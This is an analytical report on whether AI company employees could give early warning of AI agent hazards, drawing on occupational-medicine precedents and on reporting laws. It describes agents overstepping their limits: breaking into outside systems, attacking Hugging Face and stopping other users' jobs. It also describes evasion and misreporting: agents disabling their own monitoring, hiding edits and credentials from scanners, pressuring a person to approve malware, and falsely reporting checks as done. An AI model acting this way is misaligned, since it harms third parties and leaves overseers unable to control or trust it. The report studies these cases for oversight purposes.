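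For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said no user data had been mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Both articles rely on The Information's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation.

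The agent published its answer without permission, which put bad advice in front of someone who had not asked the agent for it. Meta left this out when it said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by checking it. Meta's account is a fair description of the last step.

This is probably the clearest sentinel case from an AI company so far. Staff were using an agent for ordinary work, the harm was obvious within hours, and any other company with a similar agent and a shared forum could have the same problem. The hazard affected third parties as well as the user, because someone failed to check a wrong answer and other people's data was exposed as a result.

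Futurism recounts other cases in which staff encountered a problem directly. A month earlier, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said an agent she was trying out on her own computer had nearly wiped her email inbox despite her instructions to stop. At Amazon, an in-house coding tool made faulty changes that contributed to at least two outages of the company's cloud service in 2025. In March 2026, Amazon's leaders promised closer oversight of changes made with AI.

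### Problems found through internal use

Staff use has also revealed hazards before a wider release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access. This is the best evidence that a small group of early users can provide a warning. However, the account comes from the company, and the use was closely monitored, so it is unclear how much the staff themselves contributed to finding the failures.

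OpenAI has also said that its automated monitor for internal coding agents caught every case that employees had reported, as well as others. If so, the monitor was more sensitive than employee reporting. But the comparison leaves out any cases that both missed, which could include a type of failure that nobody had recognised.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Many of the most serious known incidents became known in other ways. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The table lists this and other cases by incident date.

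| When it happened | What happened | Who noticed or disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during a test | Anthropic found it in August, having missed it in an earlier review |
| March 2026 | Wrong advice from an agent led to a data exposure at Meta | Meta recorded it as a serious incident; the exposure lasted almost two hours |
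| 28 May and 9 June 2026 | Agents tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, apparently without success | Transluce, an outside research lab, reported it to the Canadian government on 28 September |
| June 2026 | OpenAI agents' access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| By July 2026 | Three Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during tests | Anthropic found the cases in July, in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack |
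| 8–13 July 2026 | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| 18 July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing | The tip went to spam; Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a person into approving malware, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic disclosed it on 23 October, after an internal review |
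| By early September 2026 | OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and used other websites | Reuters made it public around the start of September |

The Canadian case may not involve OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Transluce said the attempts were consistent with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link them to the company. The Canadian government said there was no sign that its systems had been compromised.

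Anthropic held evidence of its January incident for months without noticing it. After the Hugging Face attack, the company reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three break-ins, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that an AI agent carried out the search and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, which it had engaged to investigate.

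An outsider also dealt with one of the three earlier cases before Anthropic knew about it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a Claude agent in a test published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. PyPI, the public registry hosting the package, removed it after about an hour.

Three cases in 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000. An employee who ran 1,000 sessions with the same risk would have about a 2% chance of encountering even one such case. This is only a rough guide, because cybersecurity tests are unlike everyday work and Anthropic's review missed at least one case. But it suggests why nearly all staff could fail to encounter a hazard that is serious for the public.

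In many of these incidents, no employee was using the agent. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by both companies' agents during security evaluations. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems. Interviews with staff about their own use of agents would not have uncovered events like these, so a monitoring programme would also have to include test records.

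The table probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, because the public is unlikely to hear about an engineer stopping an agent from deleting a folder. When an agent breaks into another organisation, someone outside the company has a chance to notice and a reason to speak. There is no count of the problems that staff caught early, so the share of agent hazards they notice first is unknown.

Far more incidents are under review than have been described in public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may prove minor. By then OpenAI had begun notifying organisations its agents might have affected, and Tom's Guide puts their number at more than 100.

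More cases have appeared since the start of October. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two in which agents inside OpenAI weakened the company's safety monitoring. Unlike the break-ins during tests, these happened during routine coding work of the kind staff give agents every day.

*California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 17 November 2026) reported that the state was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. California alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI accepts that signs in the weeks before the attack could have led it to respond sooner.

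## Could AI company staff serve as a deliberately watched group?

AI company staff could probably give early warning of agent failures that appear within days or weeks. They are poorly placed to warn of slower harms, such as loss of skill, because the public usually gets a similar agent before those harms would appear. The occupational cases suggest that a sentinel population is useful when it meets six conditions: its members are exposed more heavily than later users, they are exposed earlier, they are similar enough to those users, the outcome is recognisable, the amount of exposure is known, and the harm appears before wide release.

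The closest precedent is Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers. Anthropic chose them because they were among the earliest adopters of AI, and called their experience a possible "harbinger" of wider change. The same reasoning underlies sentinel populations, but Anthropic surveyed its staff only once and did not count harmful events. A brief search, which may have missed relevant work, found nobody who had proposed or argued against monitoring AI company staff the way occupational physicians monitor a workforce.

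### Heavier and earlier exposure

AI company staff probably use agents more than later users will on average. In Anthropic's survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day to debug code, and 42% used it every day to understand existing code. But engineers at some customers may use it just as much, so staff may not be more exposed than every group of later users.

Exposure also varies within the company, so investigators could compare heavy users with light ones, as they compared men by length of service at Lathrop. However, unexposed colleagues may be hard to find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code.

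How much earlier staff are exposed depends on the model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's tests and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The company released the model to a small number of partners 42 days later, on 7 April. Some outside pilot users had early versions before then, so staff had a shorter lead over them.

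In those 42 days, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, and the most concerning behaviour was of a kind that an earlier review had not caught. For that review, the company had held the model back for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks, including a replay of a week of real coding requests, and the specialists had recommended going ahead.

Anthropic's reasons are that rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of sessions, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work staff would give the model. It also says the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. The small outside pilot produced no reports of serious incidents either, but that is weak evidence of safety if such incidents are rare.

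This is good evidence that wide internal use can reveal hazards, but weaker evidence that staff can be relied on to notice them. Automated monitoring found some of the incidents, and one of the best-known occurred in a test with a simulated user.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence have incentives to scale back external release. If they did, staff would have more time to encounter a hazard before the public did.

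### Are staff enough like later users?

Anthropic's engineers are unusually skilled, and the company cautions that its findings probably do not apply to other organisations. If these engineers reported few problems with an agent, that would not show that it is safe for beginners.

Non-technical staff could be more informative than engineers because they may resemble the many customers who ask an agent for code they could not write themselves. Anthropic found that 51.5% of their Claude Code use was for finding and fixing faults, and 12.7% was for data analysis. A monitoring programme that recruited only engineers would leave out these employees.

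The agents that staff use also differ from the public versions. Kwon and Casper note that companies sometimes use "helpful-only" models internally, designed to comply with any request. Employees may also be able to change an agent's standing instructions or let it modify internal code and start training runs. With fewer safeguards and wider permissions, an agent can do more damage inside the company than a customer's agent. Internal use could therefore produce false alarms about the public version as well as false reassurance.

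Test results for Claude Mythos 5 suggest that correcting for this would be difficult. Its public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In web browsing, safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 29.7% to 6.5%. In coding, a different set of safeguards cut it only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

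These attackers had many attempts, so the percentages do not measure the risk in ordinary use. But if staff worked without the safeguards, their experience would overstate customers' risk much more for browsing than for coding. Investigators would need a separate correction for each hazard. They could avoid this problem only by having some staff use the public version.

Safeguards can also cause problems that staff never encounter. When Fable 5's filters detect certain topics, such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps pass the request to an older model. A fault in that handover would affect the public but not an employee who used Mythos 5 directly.

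### Which harms could people recognise?

Some agent failures are obvious to the people they affect. Anthropic describes a researcher who asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one test job. The model stopped every similar job, including those of other users, despite warnings to be careful. Colleagues whose work was interrupted would have had good reason to report it.

Other failures look like success at first. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes an engineer who asked the model to change a revenue report. The model said it had checked the whole process, but when the engineer ran the process straight away, it failed. In a second case, the model was still calling a software release healthy an hour after launch, although it had checked for only one type of error. Users can report such failures only after something else reveals them.

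Common agent failures have a background rate, because people also break software and exaggerate how well they tested it. A count of these failures, like a count of lung cancers, means little without a comparison. A few agent failures are more like angiosarcoma, because they would be very unusual in human work. For example, OpenAI reports that a model built for long tasks disguised a login credential so a security scanner would not detect it. Few engineers would do that to finish an assignment, so even one case is worth investigating.

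Unlike a chemical, an agent can also hide what it has done. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally did so. In one case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. The monitoring may have missed the most successful cover-ups, so the true rate may be higher.

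The victims may also be outsiders, as in many of the incidents of 2026. Doctors at Louisville and Lathrop could find the harm by examining the exposed workers, but an AI company's agents could damage someone else's systems without harming any of the company's employees.

### Counting the exposure

AI companies' logs can record each request an employee makes, each action the agent takes and the model version. These records could measure exposure far more precisely than the years of service that investigators used at Lathrop.

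A sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 shows how a company can turn logs into rates. Anthropic used Claude to search for clear problems and sort them into groups:

| Problem | Cases | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or checked when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
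| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Anthropic collected these cases to show where the model fell short of human researchers, but there are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Under a Poisson model, nine cases in 886 uses are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. The range should be wider if several uses came from the same person or project. Using Claude to find its own mistakes is another weakness, because it may overlook the same things twice.

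Published figures also use different denominators. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives some rates per completion (one response from the model) and others per transcript, which may contain many responses. It gives no rate per employee or per hour of use. The 200,000 transcripts in its 2025 study do not provide these rates either, because the sampling shows changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total amount of work.

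Nor can logs show whether an engineer who approved 40 changes in a day understood them or felt exhausted afterwards.

### Would the warning come in time?

The last condition can be written as an inequality. Let H be the time from first use to harm, R the time from harm until someone recognises its cause, and L the internal lead time, from first use by staff to wide release. Staff can give a warning before wide release only if:

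H + R < L

The company also needs time to act, so the margin should be more than a day or two. The table applies the inequality to the two chemicals and two AI models. For the chemicals, L is the time from the first exposure at that plant to the exposure of a later group.

| Case | H | R | L | Is H + R < L? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride at Louisville | About 26 years, from the start of polymerization in 1938 to the first known death in 1964 | About 10 years | At most 28 years for hairdressers, one of whom was using the sprays in 1966 | No |
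| DBCP at Lathrop, as it happened | About a year | About 14 years | Near zero for US farmers; at most 7 years for banana sprayers in Costa Rica and Honduras | No |
| DBCP, if the company had tested sperm every six months | About a year | Up to six months | As above | No for farmers; probably yes for many banana sprayers |
| Mythos Preview, reckless actions | Within a single task | Less than 42 days for the incidents Anthropic reported | 42 days to limited release | Yes |
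| Mythos Preview, loss of skill | Probably months or years | Unknown | 42 days to limited release | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's long-running model, bypassing restrictions | About an hour in one case | Unknown, but before any wide release | At least two months | Yes |

Vinyl chloride's harm appeared too slowly to give a warning before release. Even if the plant's doctors had understood the first death immediately, hairdressers would have been using the sprays within two years. With DBCP, most of the delay came from the failure to test workers. Regular testing from 1962 could have revealed the damage by about 1964, too late for the first American farmers but before many of the banana workers were exposed.

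The entry for OpenAI's model is less precise because the company has not said when internal use began. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI said it had announced a mathematical result from the model about two months earlier, and that access was still limited and internal. By the time of that statement, it had found the failures, paused the model, added safeguards and restored access.

Many agent failures take much longer to recognize than to cause harm. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August. The time to harm (H) was close to zero, but the time to recognition (R) was about seven months, five times the lead time for Mythos Preview. A company could get such warnings much earlier by searching its logs promptly, whereas no doctor could have shortened the latency of angiosarcoma.

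Lead time can also disappear when a hazard affects third parties. OpenAI had told its long-running model to report the results of a test only in an internal channel. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other developers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Although the harm was slight, keeping the model unreleased did not protect people outside the company.

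AI agents also change much faster than chemicals. Nearly all the significant incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed the training in response. The final version seemed much improved, but staff had less time to test it. Waiting longer for evidence about one version would leave less time to study its replacement.

Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, is dated 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a further version. An engineer who took a year to lose the ability to find faults might have used four or five models in that time. Investigators would then struggle to tell which model was responsible, as researchers do when workers have been exposed to several carcinogens. They could still study the effects of using agents in general, but the public would be using agents at the same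 time.

### An illustrative design

The illustrative design below uses round numbers that do not describe any real company. It covers 3,000 employees who each average 20 agent-hours a week. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour, so two agents running side by side for an hour count as two agent-hours. Over a 13-week quarter, the staff would produce 780,000 agent-hours.

Before the quarter begins, the company publishes a list of reportable events and defines which are serious. For instance, an event could be serious if it harms someone who did not set the task, or takes more than a day to repair. The list works like the SHE(O) list, except that staff can also report anything odd not on it.

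| Reportable event | Most likely source of a report | What the source may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses access it was not given | Automated search of logs | Methods the search does not recognise |
| Agent deletes or changes something outside its task | Colleague who owns the data | Files nobody opens for months |
| Agent sends private material outside the company | Security team or outside recipient | Copies that nobody reports |
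| Agent interferes with an outside system | Logs or the affected organisation | Attempts that look like normal traffic |
| Agent claims to have done a check it did not do | User or code reviewer | Claims nobody checks |
| User can no longer do or check a task alone | Survey and test without AI | People who decline to take part |

Investigators count each type of event separately and divide each count by agent-hours. They record the agent version, permissions and safeguards in use, and keep tests separate from everyday work. They also record the number of actions, because an agent that works faster can do more damage in an hour.

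Suppose staff count 12 cases of unauthorised access in the first quarter, or about 15 per million agent-hours, and 24 in the next quarter, after a new model arrives. If the underlying risk were unchanged, a difference at least this large would occur about 6.5% of the time. The company should examine the cases immediately, but the count alone would not prove that the new model was worse.

Surveys can cover harm that the logs don't show. Every six months, staff would answer the same questions about fatigue, how many agents they supervise, how often they accept work without reading it, and whether they could have done that work alone. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to recall their AI use from a year earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points, so a rise from 41% to 59% of someone's work would not have shown. Asking for current use as a number each time would avoid relying on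 memory and would record smaller changes.

The questionnaire also asked for names. Investigators need to link each person's answers over time, but an outside body could hold the names and give the company only combined results.

The comparison group consists of engineers with similar experience at companies that use only released agents. Including them could show whether early access or heavier use makes a difference, but not the effect of using no AI. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April on how people think AI is changing their work, and it might help with recruiting participants or writing questions.

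The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of the comparison group say they often approve code they do not understand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among AI company staff, investigators would need about 1,100 people in each group. With 132 in each, the number in Anthropic's survey, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 35%.

A random sample from each group also takes a short programming test without AI twice a year. About 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is much smaller than the difference in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The investigators would compare changes in each person's score, because the groups might differ in ability from the start.

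People who leave the company remain in the study for three years. If 15% left each year, 39% of the original staff would be gone after three years. Suppose 10% of those who stayed had lost an important skill, compared with 20% of those who left. A study of current employees would report 10%, but the figure for the original group would be about 14%. Former employees may also speak more freely, and some will have moved to jobs with less AI, where a lost skill is easier to notice.

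### What the design could detect

If none of the 3,000 employees has a serious event in a quarter, then by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 per person. At that risk, 10 million users could have 10,000 serious events in a quarter. The table shows how likely the staff would be to have at least one event at different levels of risk, and what each level would mean for the public.

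| True risk per person in a quarter | Chance of at least one event among 3,000 staff | Expected events among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 |

These figures assume that someone recognises and reports every event. If staff reported only half, the upper limit after a quarter with no reports would double to 20,000 events among the public.

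A short lead time also raises the limit. In 42 days, the staff would be observed for less than half of a three-month quarter. If the risk were constant over time and no employee had a serious event, there could still be about 22,000 serious events among 10 million users in their first quarter. The staff also could not detect a harm that took longer than 42 days to appear, however many employees the company had.

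Heavier use can strengthen the evidence if risk depends on the amount of use. With no serious events in 780,000 agent-hours, the upper limit on the rate is about 3.8 per million agent-hours. If 10 million members of the public each ran agents for two hours a week, they could have up to 1,000 serious events in a quarter's 260 million agent-hours. This is a tenth of the earlier limit, because each employee runs agents ten times as much as a member of the public.

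The lower figure would suit a fault that is equally likely in any hour of work, such as randomly deleting files. The higher figure would be safer for a harm that depends on who the user is, because extra hours of expert use cannot show how an agent affects beginners.

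## Who would have to read the warning for it to protect anyone else?

If an engineer reports that an agent has deleted a colleague's files, the company can correct its own agent, but rivals with similar agents and customers who are about to get one learn nothing. The discovery at Louisville helped workers at other plants because Goodrich told the government, whereas Maltoni's animal results had not helped them because manufacturers kept those results secret.

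Staff observations at AI companies can reach outsiders through legally required incident reports, employees who go to the authorities, or outside evaluators whom a few companies have recently let in.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

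Few agent failures meet the definition. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The one category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

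Meta would probably not have had to report its data exposure in March, which injured nobody. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody either, but The Standard reports that investigators found the agents had often tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether that deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A law with this threshold leaves out most near misses, which are the events a sentinel population is most likely to see first.

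Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a report on what happens when staff use agents, but the summary need not mention deleted files or engineers who can no longer check code.

The public will see little of this information. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised, combined information on incidents, once a year from January 2027.

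New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category could plausibly cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems, even if nobody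 is hurt. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

Congress could override the state laws. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that would replace significant parts of them. The post also relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied at length, citing SB 53 as part of Anthropic's safety record.

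### Would a report arrive in time?

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they cannot shorten the seven months that Anthropic took to find its January break-in. They also add a delay of their own. If D is the time from recognition until the warning reaches someone outside the company who can act on it, outsiders will get the warning before wide release only if:

H + R + D < L

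For Mythos Preview, L was 42 days. Suppose staff had recognised a reportable incident on day 30. A company that took the full 15 days California allows would have reported it three days after the release. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have reported the incident nine days before the release. There would have been about a 13% chance of a quarterly summary falling due in the remaining 12 days.

Evidence can disappear even faster. OpenAI agents that tried to get data from Australian government and United Nations websites used disposable email accounts that expired after 48 hours. According to Information Age, the security firm Asymmetric Security could not rule out that the agents had seen sensitive data, partly because records from those accounts were gone.

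A report to a regulator may also fail to reach the organisation that was harmed. An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare system in June, and Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long to inform the Government". A confidential report to an office in California would not have informed the Australian government.

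### What protects an employee who speaks?

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

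These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who uses an agent all day would probably not qualify. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, but an agent can behave alarmingly without anyone breaking the law. New York's general law is somewhat broader because it also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

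SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act and, in some circumstances, those who go public. It is uncertain how much the directive could help someone employed in San Francisco.

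### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with an employee's level of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

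That month Anthropic also engaged METR to investigate the break-ins by its models, and said employees could share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a broader arrangement under which six METR staff now have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages employees to treat the six like colleagues working on the same risks. With some exceptions, an engineer who notices something odd can therefore tell an outsider without breaking the company's rules.

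NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove material in three narrowly defined categories: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design). METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

These terms give METR more freedom than it had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review under the older arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. But the reviewers could not have learned from staff anything that the company had left out of its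 report.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic's system has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need approval first. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in that tier.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Press reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had also worked on OpenAI's investigation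 of the Hugging Face attack.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on the app Signal. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

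All three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

| Researcher | What the researcher says |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, then dismissed him over how he communicated with it |
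| Balesni | He had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sending it |
| Wang | OpenAI said she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email; she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

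The public evidence is not enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI has not described the additional breach, and disappearing messages leave no complete record. The researchers had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning visible to people, so they had a plausible reason to suspect retaliation. But people who raise safety concerns can also break rules on confidential information.

The dismissals could discourage reporting whichever account is correct. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but the fear he describes would be understandable if employees could not tell which conversations were allowed. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to say clearly how employees may work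 with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

### OpenAI's agreements with evaluators

Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems. METR, which had by then hired Greenblatt, said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. One claim they will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because they give evaluators access to only some of the resources employees use.

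Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule helps keep rumours out of a public report, but it would severely limit a programme that relied on staff as a warning system. Apollo could check a claim about unauthorised access against the logs. It would have much more trouble verifying that engineers were exhausted or were approving code they no longer understood, because the evidence comes mainly from the engineers themselves.

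The routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who reports to whom | How fast | What the public sees | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Developers or members of the public to the Office of Emergency Services | Developers: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Combined information once a year from 2027 | Developers' reports are exempt from public records law |
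| California, internal use | Large developers to the same office | Usually every three months | No required publication | Same exemption |
| California, whistleblowing | Certain safety staff to state or federal authorities, or inside the company | Whenever they choose | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Ban on retaliation |
| New York | Large developers to the state | 72 hours | Annual reports by the oversight office | General labour law, for employees |
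| EU | Providers to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | No routine publication | Whistleblower Directive, for employees |
| METR at Anthropic | Employees to METR | Whenever they talk | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Company permission to share |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Employees to Apollo | During a four-month pilot | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | Company permission to talk |

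### The missing reporting standard

In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend) in training, testing and public use. The company said it was developing a framework to share "soon", but it is unclear whether it has published one since. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same month, also says there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

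Without a standard, each company decides what is serious enough to disclose. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it. Reuters then found that the agents had violated their test instructions by leaving messages for each other on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's. OpenAI compared such activity to spam and said it was prioritizing cases that affected third parties more seriously.

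Some ranking by severity is unavoidable, because *Information Age* reports that OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. But a ranking based only on damage would put the messages on the teacher's website near the bottom, even though agents had also used a makeshift message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. A useful standard would require companies to report certain kinds of behaviour even when the behaviour caused little harm, much as a single case of a condition on the SHE(O) list is enough to start an investigation. It would also need a common denominator, such as agent-hours, so that outsiders could compare companies' figures.

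### How much needs to stay secret?

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An incident report can spread a hazard if it reveals a method others can copy. Logs of staff use may contain customers' data or employees' private messages. Engineers may be less willing to admit that they approved code without reading it if their names could appear in a published report.

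Evaluators who work with several companies could also reveal one company's secrets to another. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes other precautions, such as letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

The case for independent access rests partly on what companies have missed. Anthropic found its January break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo now does embedded evaluation, so it benefits from this argument, but the attack did involve agents being tested inside OpenAI.

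Even partial access can be useful. METR's 91-page report on the attack relied on only some of OpenAI's data, but the investigation helped establish that about 700 agents had acted together. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

Most of the arguments for secrecy apply to methods, designs and personal details. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of incidents, the type of behaviour, the model version and the date of discovery. A company could publish that information without naming an engineer or explaining how an agent broke into a system.

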